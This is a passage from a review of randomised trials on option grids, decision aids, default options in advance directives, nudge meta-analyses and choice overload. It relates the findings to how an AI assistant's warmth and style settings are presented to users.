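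The researchers measured decision quality, the main outcome, with separate scores for knowledge, whether the surgery matched the woman's preferences, and how much she took part in the decision.

| Outcome | Text grid compared with usual care (95% interval) | Picture grid compared with usual care (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.23 higher (0.12 lower to 0.58 higher) | 0.27 higher (0.01 to 0.53) |
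| Surgery matched preferences | 0.04 higher (0.77 lower to 0.83 higher) | 0.36 lower (0.86 lower to 0.12 higher) |
| Taking part in the decision | 1.18 higher (0.23 to 2.13) | 0.82 higher (0.01 to 1.62) |
| Involvement scored from recordings, 0–100 | 28.9 higher (8.0 to 49.9) | 24.7 higher (5.9 to 43.5) |
| Regret, all follow-ups combined | 6.5 lower (34.5 lower to 21.5 higher) | 19.2 lower (39.5 lower to 1.2 higher) |

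Both grids increased involvement. Only the picture grid clearly improved knowledge, but the text grid's estimated effect was almost as large and came from far fewer patients. The two grids did not differ significantly on any outcome, so the trial gives little reason to think pictures work better than text for patients in general. Neither grid changed which operation women chose or how well the operation matched their preferences.

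The picture grid reduced regret by 23.2 points (1.0 to 45.3) about a week after surgery, but not at 12 weeks or one year. Only 62 women in the picture group and 56 in usual care answered the survey at one year. The early figure is also questionable because regret averages about 16.5 out of 100 across studies of health decisions, so most groups could not improve by 23 points on the usual scale. Either these women had unusually high regret to begin with or the scoring differed from the usual method.

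About a third of the women had lower socioeconomic status, meaning they had at least two of lower income, less education and poor insurance. The picture grid narrowed the gap in knowledge between them and better-off women (by 0.36 on the same scale as the table, interval 0.09 to 0.63). It also slightly narrowed the gap in quality of life between women with low and higher health literacy. But it did not narrow the gaps in involvement, the operation chosen, or the match between surgery and preferences. A tool may therefore improve disadvantaged patients' knowledge without reducing inequality in other parts of the decision.

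In one worrying result, women with less education had more regret relative to better-educated women with the text grid than with usual care, by about 51 points (17 to 84). Durand and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a group of 66 women and five surgeons. It is also one of many subgroup comparisons, some of which would show a difference by chance.

Having only 16 surgeons limits the whole trial. Results varied widely between surgeons, so a few especially good communicators in one group could shift its average. The researchers adjusted for this, which is partly why the intervals are so wide. Two of the researchers, Durand and Elwyn, receive consulting income from the company that licenses the grids.

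The most recent grid trial, *The UPFRONT project* (Forcino, Durand and colleagues, 2024), introduced a grid for uterine fibroids (benign growths in the womb) into routine care at five US gynaecology practices, one at a time. Of 74 eligible gynaecologists, 72 agreed to use it, and it reached 2,553 patients. Among patients who said they had received the grid, 69% gave top marks for involvement, compared with 59% of those who said they had not. But among all surveyed patients, the share was almost the same before the grid's introduction (64%) as after it (63%).

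Forcino and colleagues think the grid works but too few patients received it. This is possible, because the interval around the before-and-after comparison includes a rise of about 4 points, which is what a true 10-point benefit would produce if four in ten patients got the grid. Alternatively, clinicians who hand out grids may already involve their patients more, in which case the 10-point gap overstates the grid's effect. An AI company would face the same problem if it compared users who had opened its settings page with users who hadn't.

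### Similar tools for stroke prevention and diabetes

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants (drugs that reduce clotting) lower that risk but can cause serious bleeding. *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Kunneman, Branda and colleagues, 2020) tested an online tool for discussing this trade-off during a visit. The tool shows the patient's own risk of stroke, with and without treatment, as a picture of 100 people. The clinician and patient then compare drugs on issues such as cost, bleeding and the need for regular tests.

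The trial included 922 patients seen by 151 clinicians. The researchers randomised visits instead of clinicians, so a doctor could use the tool with one patient and not with the next. This makes it less likely that a few good communicators all end up in the same group.

The tool raised involvement by 4.2 points out of 100 (2.8 to 5.6). Clinicians and patients discussed cost in 90% of visits with the tool and 64% without it, and they discussed how to reverse the drug's effects in 80% of visits with the tool and 47% without it. But patients didn't learn much more. With the tool, 77.5% got at least five of six knowledge questions right, compared with 72.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 11% of patients who used the tool could estimate their own risk of stroke even roughly, although the tool had displayed it to them, compared with 9% in standard care. Treatment choices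 were about the same in both groups.

The tool improved clinicians' opinions of the discussions much more than patients' opinions. Clinicians were satisfied with 88% of the discussions that used it and 62% of those that didn't. About nine in ten patients in both groups would recommend the approach their clinician had used. Approval from the professionals who use a tool is therefore weak evidence that it helps the people making the choice.

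The diabetes tool is a set of cards, each comparing drugs on one topic: weight change, daily routine, blood sugar, testing, dangerously low blood sugar, or cost. The patient and clinician decide together which cards to look at. In *Making sense of diabetes medication decisions*, Kunneman, Branda and colleagues (2021) randomised 20 primary care practices, with 99 clinicians and 350 patients, to use the cards or not. Clinicians in both groups also received treatment guidelines.

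Patients whose clinicians used the cards got 52% of knowledge questions right, compared with 45% in usual care. Patient involvement was 7.3 points higher (2.9 to 11.8), though this is based on only the 144 visits with a usable recording. The cards made no significant difference to the treatment chosen, whether patients took their medicine, or their blood sugar a year later. The trial fell short of its target of 660 patients, so it could have missed moderate effects on these outcomes.

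Interviews with 26 of the patients help show what the cards added. One woman used them to discuss a drug that cost $9 a day, compared with a dime for her current one. She thought her doctor had learned something about prices too. Another woman chose the topics that mattered to her, including side effects, and her clinician then recommended a tablet she was willing to consider.

### Separating the table from the conversation

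In most of these trials, clinicians received the tool and training in how to use it at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Training alone might lead a physiotherapist to involve patients more. Kinsey and colleagues interviewed all 72 patients in the knee trial and found that they had trouble distinguishing what they had learned from the grid from what the physiotherapist had told them. Patients who had used the grid seemed more aware that they had several options. One man said he had believed that everybody who had a knee replacement eventually got back to normal, until he read otherwise on the grid.

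The best evidence on this question comes from *Effectiveness of shared decision making strategies for stroke prevention* (Ozanne, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 1,117 participants at six US medical centres. It tested two online aids with similar content about anticoagulants. Patients explored one on their own before the visit, and clinicians used the other with them during it. The researchers randomised patients to receive the pre-visit aid or not, and clinicians to use the in-visit aid or not, which produced four groups.

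| Group | Involvement, 0–100 | Knowledge questions right | Decisional conflict, 0–100 | Patients on newer anticoagulants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 31.6 | 76% | 25.8 | 64% |
| Patient aid only | 35.4 | 84% | 23.2 | 66% |
| Consultation aid only | 44.5 | 82% | 20.0 | 68% |
| Both | 43.7 | 84% | 19.5 | 70% |

Reading the pre-visit aid alone improved patients' knowledge, and they scored as well as patients who had both aids. The consultation aid accounted for most of the increase in patient involvement, and when clinicians were already using it, adding the pre-visit aid had no clear further benefit. Decisional conflict fell by 5.8 points with the consultation aid alone. The 2.6-point fall with the pre-visit aid alone was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two aids. The groups did not differ significantly in the treatment chosen.

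The result for involvement partly reflects how it was measured. Observers score what the clinician does during the visit, which favours a tool that clinicians use during the visit, as Ozanne and colleagues acknowledge. The result for conflict is more informative, because patients reported it themselves. It suggests that a conversation may help people feel surer of a decision, beyond what they learn from reading, but the evidence is not strong.

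Even this trial had no group that read a table and then chose alone, since every patient went on to see a clinician. Knudsen, Søndergaard and colleagues, in *Effects of patient decision aids used pre-consult or in-consult*, found no direct comparison of the two kinds of aid among the trials they pooled, so the evidence on this point rests heavily on Ozanne and colleagues. A user who opens a settings page is most like a patient in the patient-aid group, but has nobody to see afterwards. The trial gives some reason to expect that a good explanation on the page would teach her something, but much less reason to expect that she would feel surer of her choice.

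A conversation doesn't guarantee attention to what matters most to the patient, either. In the anticoagulation trial, the discussion began with the patient's top priority in only 12.7% of visits with the tool, compared with 7.1% in standard care. For Ruth, the equivalent would be a long discussion of emojis and answer length before anyone mentioned whether her assistant would criticise the bakery plan.

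Sometimes the table affects a decision after the conversation is over. One patient in the diabetes trial went through the side effects with her clinician and decided not to change her medicine. A few days later she looked at the information again and phoned to say she was ready to switch.

### Why an unchanged choice rate can hide better matches

Trials often report the percentage of patients who chose each treatment. That percentage can stay the same even when a tool helps more people choose the treatment that suits them, because equally many may switch in each direction. In a hypothetical group of 100 women choosing between two operations, this could happen if each operation would suit 50 of them better.

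| | Usual care | With a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to removing the tumour, and choose it | 35 | 45 |
| Suited to removing the tumour, but choose removing the breast | 15 | 5 |
| Suited to removing the breast, and choose it | 35 | 45 |
| Suited to removing the breast, but choose removing the tumour | 15 | 5 |
| **Total who choose removing the breast** | **50** | **50** |
| **Total with the operation that suits them** | **70** | **90** |

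With the grid, 20 more women have the operation that suits them, but a researcher who counted only how many women had each operation would find no effect. The same could happen with a warmth setting. If Ruth moved from More to Default and a beginner poet moved from Default to More, the share of users on each setting would stay the same.

The overall rate of an operation can stay the same because nobody switched, or because as many patients switched to it as switched away. If usual care steers most mismatched patients towards the same operation, better matching would change the rate. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to measure whether each patient's choice fits what she wants.

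The breast cancer trial measured this and found no improvement with either grid. The intervals are wide enough to allow for some benefit, but the estimate for the picture grid was slightly unfavourable. The anticoagulation and stroke-prevention trials did not test it. The "concordance" they both report is whether patient and clinician gave the same account of the decision after the visit. The two can agree on which drug they chose even if another would have suited the patient better.

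The diabetes trial indirectly tests whether the cards led to better matches between patients and drugs, since people may be more likely to keep taking a drug that fits their lives. Patients in the card group had their medicine available on 94% of days, compared with 89% in usual care, but the difference could be due to chance, and there was little room for improvement. Matching may have improved undetected in these trials, but none of them provides good evidence that it did.

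Durand and colleagues suggest that tools used during the visit may influence the choice less than aids that patients read beforehand. They cite reviews in which decision aids for early breast cancer led more women to have only the tumour removed. They report that a review of tools for use during visits, *The impact and utility of encounter patient decision aids* by Scalia, Durand and colleagues, found no such effect on treatment choice. But a pre-visit aid tested by Ozanne and colleagues did not change treatment choices either, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

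Many patients in these trials also had little reason to switch. In the anticoagulation trial, 79% were already taking an anticoagulant or had done so within the past six months, and their decisional conflict was low even without the tool. In the stroke-prevention trial, 71% had been taking an anticoagulant for more than two months. After the diabetes trial, Kunneman and colleagues proposed testing such tools on patients whose current treatment fits them badly, such as those who are dissatisfied with it or struggle to stick to it. This would give a tool more room to improve the match between patients and treatments, but it would miss people like Ruth, who is satisfied with a setting that works against her priorities.

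## Trials of defaults and adviser recommendations

Decision aids and option grids rarely changed how many patients chose each treatment, but marking one option in advance did. In two trials with seriously ill patients, the share who put comfort ahead of longer life differed by 34 percentage points in one trial and 26 in the other, depending on which option the researchers had marked in advance. When the researchers explained this to the patients, almost none changed their answers.

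### Two trials of advance directives

An advance directive is a legal document in which a person records the treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. For *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) recruited 132 outpatients in Philadelphia who had incurable chest diseases and no advance directive. They randomly gave each patient one of three forms.

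All three forms offered the same options. Patients chose an overall goal, either extending life or minimising pain and suffering, and then accepted or declined each of five treatments, such as a feeding tube. They could leave any of these questions open. The researchers had marked one form with minimising pain and suffering as the goal and the treatments as declined, marked another with extending life as the goal and the treatments as accepted, and left the third unmarked. To reject a marked option, a patient crossed it out and initialled a different one.

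In *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days*, Halpern, Small and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 515 patients at 20 clinics and followed them for a median of 18 months. About three quarters of the patients had cancer.

| | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Life extension marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013: chose comfort, patients who returned the form | 77% | 61% | 43% |
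| 2013: chose comfort, all patients | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 2013: declined a feeding tube, patients who returned the form | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| 2013: declined resuscitation, patients who returned the form | 42% | 32% | 20% |
| 2020: chose comfort, patients who returned the form | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| 2020: chose comfort, all patients | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

Many patients never returned a valid form. The 2013 results rest on 94 forms and the 2020 results on 264. The rows for all patients count everyone who returned nothing as not choosing comfort. Halpern and colleagues consider that implausible, but it avoids the bias that would arise if patients who disliked the comfort form didn't send it back. In that case, the 2013 figure of 77% is too high. The 2013 percentages imply that about 26 of the 40 patients with the comfort form returned it, compared with 33 of the 43 with the unmarked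 form. In 2020 the return rates were 51%, 55% and 55%, so such a bias could explain much less of the difference.

The order of the options also complicates the 2013 result, because people tend to pick whatever comes first and the researchers always put the marked option first. The unmarked form also listed comfort first, so it differed from the comfort form only in the mark. The life-extension form differed from the unmarked form in both the mark and the order, so some of its effect may be due to the order.

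After patients in the 2013 trial returned their forms, a researcher phoned them and explained what a default is and how the other forms differed. The researcher then read their choices back and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of 95 wanted to reconsider. One changed only the person who would make decisions for him, and the other never completed a new form. Two months later, 78 patients rated their satisfaction with the planning, and the average was above 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

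The main outcome in the 2020 trial was hospital-free days, meaning days alive and out of hospital. The median was 554 with the comfort form, 550 with the life-extension form and 486 with the unmarked form. Compared with the unmarked form, the rate of hospital-free days was 1.05 times as high with the comfort form (95% interval 0.90 to 1.23) and 1.03 times as high with the life-extension form (0.88 to 1.20), so there was no clear difference. The groups also had similar quality of life, decisional conflict, hospital admissions, hospital costs and places of death. Halpern and his team had expected the comfort default to improve quality of life, lower costs or raise satisfaction, as he wrote in *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), but it did none of these.

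One reason may be that the share of all patients choosing comfort differed by only 12 percentage points between the two marked forms, so even a large effect on the care of patients whose choice depended on the form would barely change the group average.

In *Choices Influenced by Defaults Are More Likely to be Overridden*, Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues tested another explanation with 1,706 people playing patients and their spouses. The "patients" completed an advance directive with or without comfort care pre-selected. Both partners then imagined that the patient would die without treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter. When the patient had chosen comfort care, the odds that someone would override that choice were 1.5 times as high if it had been pre-selected. People were less confident in choices made on the form with comfort care pre-selected,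 which explained a small part of the effect. The scenario was imaginary and gave everyone a reason to override comfort care, so real families might behave differently.

Defaults can change care when they act on it directly. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Describes Benefits of Ordering Palliative Care in EHR by Default* reports on hospitals whose computer systems ordered a palliative care consultation by default. Patients who had a consultation only because of that order had 9.6% shorter hospital stays, and more patients went from hospital to hospice care. A behaviour setting resembles the hospital order more than the advance directive. If an AI company pre-selected "More warmth", the setting would affect every reply without anyone reconsidering the setting first.

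Defaults also affected the choices of Chinese cancer patients in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*. When comfort was pre-selected, 32.6% chose it, compared with 16.3% on an equivalent form without a default. When life extension was pre-selected, 66.0% chose it, compared with 37.2% on its equivalent form without a default. However, 58.1% chose life extension on the no-default form used in the comfort comparison, so the size of the life-extension effect depends heavily on which no-default form is the baseline.

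### The size of default effects

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-in design with an opt-out design. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, this meant that 27 more people in every 100 took an option when it was the default.

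To get d from two percentages, researchers can use a formula based on the arcsine, the inverse of the sine function:

d = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

In the 2020 advance-directive trial, 63.5% of patients chose comfort care when the form preselected it, compared with 37.5% when the form preselected life extension. This is an effect size (Cohen's h) of about 0.53. The 2013 figures of 77% and 43% give 0.71. The effects on very ill patients making a serious decision were therefore close to the average for defaults in general.

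The effect varied a lot across the 58 results. Of these, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, 10 showed no significant effect, and the other 2 found that people were significantly less likely to take the default. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and probably smaller for environmental choices. A company choosing a default for its AI assistant can expect it to affect users' choices, but can't predict the size of that effect from the average.

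A later dispute concerns nudges, a broader category that covers any change in how options are presented that influences choices without removing options. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects and found an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) replied that researchers are more likely to publish positive results, and that properly correcting for this leaves no evidence that nudges work. Their corrected average was 0.04, and another team using a different correction got −0.01.

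Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes how people interpret these corrected averages. It points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, and that both corrections assume the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, a great many negative results must have gone unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Under Maier and colleagues' model, the true effects that are positive still average 0.26.

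That last figure, 0.26, mostly reflects how much effects vary, because the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average. For a curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly the spread in that model, the positive half averages 0.24. Under that model, someone who couldn't predict which nudges would work would still expect almost no benefit on average.

Replication Index is more convincing when it warns against averaging unlike things, a practice that Data Colada, a blog on research methods, also criticises. One "nudge" in the pool, serving cafeteria customers bigger portions, had an effect of 3.08. Defaults are a narrower category, and neither corrected average is specific to them. The team that estimated −0.01 named defaults as a possible exception. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own results for missing studies, they estimated that eight were missing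 and that adding them would raise the average to 0.80. They advise caution about their checks for bias because the results vary so much, but there is little sign that default effects merely reflect selective publication.

### Why people keep the default

Researchers have proposed three main explanations:

- **Effort.** Keeping the default takes less work and less thought than changing it.
- **Implied recommendation.** People assume that whoever chose the default thinks it is a good option.
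- **Reference point.** People treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

A user might leave ChatGPT's warmth on Default because changing it takes effort, or because they mistakenly believe OpenAI recommends that setting. An easier menu would reduce the effort, while a plain explanation of why OpenAI chose the default would correct the mistaken belief.

Jachimowicz and colleagues asked two trained coders to rate how strongly each study's design would trigger each mechanism. Effects were larger in studies where the default seemed to imply a recommendation or to represent the status quo. Effort ratings were not associated with effect size. This is only weak evidence against effort as a mechanism, because the coders were judging from study descriptions and researchers had rarely made switching hard. Governments sometimes make it hard. Chile once let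 people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when renewing an identity card, then began requiring a notarised statement.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) separated the mechanisms more directly. Well-educated volunteers, with an average age of about 50, filled in a hypothetical advance directive with either comfort or life extension pre-selected. Some learned about the defaults before filling in the form and others only afterwards. All were told that other participants had received the opposite default, so they were unlikely to take the pre-selected answers as advice. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing pre-selected, where keeping an answer took as many clicks as changing it.

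| Average share choosing comfort across five treatments | Comfort default | Life-extension default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Second form, told before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

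Telling people about the defaults beforehand reduced the difference by nearly half. Some of the usual effect may therefore come from an implied recommendation, although a warning could also make people think harder. But a difference of 8 to 11 points remained on a form with no defaults, which neither an implied recommendation nor the effort of crossing out an answer can explain. The earlier marks may have led people to think of reasons for the marked option, which would fit with the default acting as a reference point. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people may also have wanted to be consistent, or been unwilling to think about the question again.

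Other experiments support the idea that defaults influence people by implying a recommendation. *Nudgeability* describes experiments in which people imagined choosing university courses, some of which were already selected. These preselected courses had more influence when people learned that the university administration had selected them. In *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, a default's influence also depended on why people thought it had been selected. In an experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, a default had less influence when people distrusted its source. Users may trust an AI company to know which setting works best, or may suspect that it chose the one that keeps them chatting.

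The evidence that mental effort helps explain the effect of defaults is also stronger than the coders' ratings suggest. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found in four experiments that defaults favouring action had more influence when people had little time to decide. People in a hurry have less chance to work out whether another option would suit them better, even if switching takes one click.

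### When an adviser recommends the other option

The advance-directive trials didn't record what patients wanted before they saw the form, so they can't show whether a default led any particular patient to choose against an existing preference. Experiments on doctors' recommendations come closer to showing this, because they can test advice that contradicts a preference that is already known.

Gurmankin and colleagues (2002) gave volunteers imaginary medical decisions in which one option was clearly better for their health. A doctor's recommendation against that option made people less likely to choose it. Mendel and colleagues (2012) asked patients with schizophrenia or multiple sclerosis to make an imaginary choice between treatments, then told them that a doctor recommended the one they had not preferred. Nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia and about a quarter of those with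 multiple sclerosis followed the recommendation.

Following such advice can be sensible, because a doctor usually knows more than the patient about how well a treatment works. But her recommendation is much weaker evidence of how much the patient would mind the side effects. These patients couldn't ask the imaginary doctor for reasons, and their choices had no real consequences, so the shares who switched may not carry over to real decisions. The experiments still show that people sometimes give up a preference they have already expressed.

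In practice, recommendations and defaults often occur together. Halpern told GeriPal that when a patient is too ill to benefit from resuscitation, he tells the family that doctors would not normally do chest compressions in this situation, and asks whether that seems reasonable. The family can object, but does not have to make the decision from scratch. He thinks doctors should usually discuss the patient's goals before making statements like this.

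A recommendation can also persuade for reasons unrelated to its content. On the same podcast, the medical ethicist Jenny Blumenthal-Barby recalled agreeing to an eye operation she would otherwise have refused. Her surgeon had told her he had the same condition, had undergone the operation three times, and loved swimming as much as she did. If a friendly manner has a similar effect in an AI assistant, users who choose a warmer setting may also become more likely to follow its advice.

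Designers of decision aids tend to avoid making recommendations. Blumenthal-Barby said the developers she worked with refused to tell patients which option best matched their own ratings, because the developers considered this too directive. Their refusal is consistent with the finding that aids make patients less likely to leave the decision to their clinician. But a recommendation based on the patient's values is less likely to override those values than one based on the adviser's. For example, a tool that used Ruth's ranking would suggest Default or Less. She would know why the tool had suggested it and could still refuse.

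### Unsettled preferences or overridden ones

A strong default effect could mean that people had no settled preference, or that the default overrode one. In the 2020 trial, among patients who returned the form, 37.5% chose comfort even when life extension was marked, and 36.5% didn't choose it even when comfort was marked. If nobody chose an option just to defy the form, the remaining patients, roughly 26%, went along with whichever option was marked. On the unmarked form, 49.5% chose comfort, which suggests that without a default, about 12 of those 26 in every 100 would choose comfort and 14 would not.

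Halpern believes that patients like these have no deep-seated preferences. People rarely make decisions about the end of life, and they get little chance to learn from the results. If they had firm views, he argues, a mark on a form could not have swayed so many of them, and they would have changed their answers once they knew about it. People reject defaults when they care enough. Halpern and colleagues cite Medicare's drug coverage, where the default plan made people pay the first $250 a year themselves and most Americans chose a plan without that charge.

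But the phone call was a weak test because the researcher read out the patient's earlier choices and asked whether to change them, which made those choices the new default. When Loewenstein and colleagues gave people a fresh, unmarked form, the share choosing comfort after a life-extension default rose from 30.2% to 36.3%. Some people switched to comfort, but most of the difference between the default groups remained.

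Equal satisfaction doesn't settle the question either, because scores above 4.5 out of 5 leave little room for one group to score higher than another. Nor could any patient compare her choice with the one she would have made on a different form. Ruth's satisfaction with her warm assistant is weak evidence for the same reason. *Nudges and hard choices* includes these advance directives among the nudges that raise concerns about autonomy in major decisions.

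*Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* compared seriously ill hospital patients who were told to answer questions about life support intuitively with others who were encouraged to deliberate. The two groups' preferences were much the same. This could mean that patients have stable leanings they can report quickly, or that deliberation doesn't help people form a preference they lack.

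The lower confidence that Cloughesy and colleagues found is also consistent with both accounts. People would feel unsure of a choice suggested by a form if they had no real preference, or if the form had led them away from what they wanted.

Both explanations are probably right about different people and different questions. In the experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, the default made no difference to people's overall goal, and more than 75% chose comfort in every condition. But the default did sway the same people's choices about dialysis and other specific treatments. They seem to have known what they wanted overall but not worked out what that implied for each treatment. The seriously ill patients in Halpern's trials were less settled, since the default changed their overall goals too. Unsettled preferences can't fully explain deference, though, because many of Mendel's patients stated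 a preference and then gave it up. A better test of defaults would ask people what matters to them, show them a form with an option pre-selected, and check whether their choices match their earlier answers.

### Active choice as an alternative

The unmarked form in the advance-directive trials was close to an active choice, because patients had to mark an option themselves, although they could leave a question blank and let relatives and doctors decide later. In the 2020 trial, the comfort default raised the share choosing comfort by 14 points compared with this form, and the life-extension default lowered it by 12. Each effect was about half the difference between the two defaults. The 27-point average from Jachimowicz and colleagues also comes from comparing opposite defaults, and they left out studies that compared a default only with a forced choice. That average therefore overstates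 how much a company would typically change people's choices by replacing an active choice with a default.

Active choice had no obvious drawback in these trials. Patients returned the unmarked form at least as often as the others and reported similar satisfaction and decisional conflict. But they had agreed to join a study about planning their care, and a nurse had explained it to them. New users of an AI assistant usually want to ask their first question right away, and some would choose any option to dismiss the menu.

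An active choice isn't neutral either, because one option has to come first. GeriPal's guests agreed that clinicians can't avoid influencing patients. Halpern wants clinicians to choose the order of options deliberately, and Blumenthal-Barby wants them to stop believing that neutrality is the only way to respect a patient's autonomy. A software company has an advantage over a clinician because it can shuffle the order for each user. People might still pick an option because it came first, but this would no longer steer them all to the same one.

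Having to choose also doesn't teach people what the options involve. If Ruth's assistant had asked on her first day how warm it should be, she would probably have picked More, and she would still have failed the knowledge test. For her choice to be informed, the assistant would have had to explain the trade-off when it asked.

A default works best when nearly everyone needs the same thing. Halpern became interested in defaults as a young intensive care doctor, when he had to write an order to raise the head of the bed for almost every patient on a ventilator, to prevent pneumonia. He thought beds should be raised by default, with an order needed only for the rare patient who should lie flat. A single default for an AI's warmth is harder to choose, because Ruth and the beginner poet need different things.

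## Experiments on the number of options and on exercises for weighing them

A menu with more options is more likely to include one that suits both Ruth and the beginner poet, but choosing from it takes more work. In experiments, the number of options makes almost no difference on average, although long menus seem to cause problems under some conditions. Exercises that help people weigh the options have a small average benefit. The most promising ones show people which option fits what they say matters to them.

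### The number of options

Choice overload is the idea that having more options makes people less likely to choose anything, or less satisfied with what they choose. The best-known evidence comes from a tasting table that Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up in a Californian supermarket, with either 6 or 24 jams. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 40% of passers-by stopped at the small display and 60% at the large one. But 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought jam, compared with 3% at the large one. Overall, 12 of every 100 passers-by bought jam when there were 6 on display, and about 2 of every 100 when there were 24.

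Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, describe a repeat of the experiment with 504 people in a German supermarket, which found no overload. They also pooled 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The average effect was d = 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means people did worse with the larger menu.

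An average of zero can hide effects in both directions. In three of the pooled experiments, the larger menu helped under one condition and hurt under another:

| Choice | Larger menu helped | Larger menu hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates, 4 or 16 | People with a clear ideal in mind: −0.36 | People without one: 0.72 |
| Pencils, 6 or 30 | Descriptions with one feature: −0.12 | Descriptions with six features: 0.81 |
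| MP3 players, 6 or 30 | Descriptions with four features: −0.28 | Descriptions with nine features: 0.54 |

Each figure comes from 80 people or fewer, so none is precise, but the pattern makes sense because people who know what they want can search a long menu for it, while others have to compare every option.

Scheibehenne and his co-authors estimated that the true effects across all 63 comparisons have a variance of 0.12 (a standard deviation of about 0.35). If those effects follow a bell curve, about 30% are overload effects of at least 0.2 and about 26% are benefits of at least that size. These percentages may be too high, because much of the variation disappeared when the researchers removed the six highest and six lowest results.

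*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when people are unsure what they prefer, the options are complex, the task is difficult (for example, because time is short), or people want to choose with as little effort as possible. Once the researchers took these four conditions into account, the overall effect of menu size was significant.

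Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, propose that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak varies between people and decisions. Suppose the curve is symmetrical and a researcher compares 6 options with 24. If the peak is at 10, the small menu is 4 options away from it and the large one 14, so people prefer the small menu. If the peak is at 20, the distances swap and people prefer the large menu by the same margin. Averaged across the two groups, the effect is zero, even though both would become less satisfied if the menu grew long enough. Zhang and Xu argue from a mathematical analysis and simulations that the conflicting results on choice overload would be unlikely if the peak did not vary. This evidence is indirect because most of the original experiments compared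 only two menu sizes.

The zero average may also understate overload. Suppose a shopper has a 10% chance of liking any given jam enough to buy it. She has a 47% chance of finding at least one such jam among 6 (1 − 0.9⁶) and a 92% chance among 24 (1 − 0.9²⁴). If shoppers bought equally often from both displays, a standard comparison would show no overload, even though many at the larger display would have missed a jam they liked. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) makes a similar argument and proposes a stricter test. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports that in this test, which used arithmetic tasks, people were more likely to take a simple default when the menu was larger. A longer settings page might likewise leave more users on Default.

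A recent experiment found no harm from a longer menu. Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, offered 652 Chinese-speaking volunteers 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises, which they could also decline. The odds of choosing an exercise were three to four times as high with 4 or 16 options as with 1. Anxious people were more satisfied with their exercise when they had more options, although the researchers had expected them to do worse with 16. Yeung and colleagues call this result tentative. The main comparison is also of limited use to a menu designer, because it is between one option and several, and the results for 4 and 16 were similar.

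ChatGPT's menus are short by these standards. They have seven base styles and three levels for each of four characteristics, although these combine into 567 possible settings. The number of options is unlikely to overwhelm someone who adjusts one control at a time. A new user may still meet several of Chernev's conditions for choice overload, because she doesn't yet know how warm an assistant she wants and would rather get on with her question.

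### Simple and complex decision aids

Designers also have to decide how much detail to give about each option. In *Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer*, Fagerlin, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,028 men having a biopsy at four US veterans' hospitals and randomly gave each man one of two booklets about treatment before he knew whether he had cancer.

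The simple booklet had a seventh-grade reading level, gave risks as numbers of people out of 100, included patients' stories and encouraged men to take an active part in the decision. The complex one had a level above ninth grade, gave side effects as percentages and also covered advanced cancer. The biopsies found early-stage cancer in 334 men, and 285 of them answered a survey before seeing the urologist.

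| Outcome | Simple booklet | Complex booklet | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions right | 53% | 48% | 5 points (−1 to 11) |
| Found it helpful for understanding treatments | 3.89 | 3.49 | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.67) |
| Interest in taking part, before the visit | 3.50 | 3.33 | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.31) |
| Interest in taking part, after the visit | 3.60 | 3.50 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) |
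| Rating of communication with the urologist | 4.28 | 4.25 | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.18) |

Men with the simple booklet spent less time reading it and knew at least as much. Before the visit, they were also more likely to be considering watchful waiting, which means having no treatment until symptoms appear. But the treatments the men eventually received did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers could trace treatment for only 216 men, and the intervals include differences of up to 19 percentage points, so a moderate effect is still possible.

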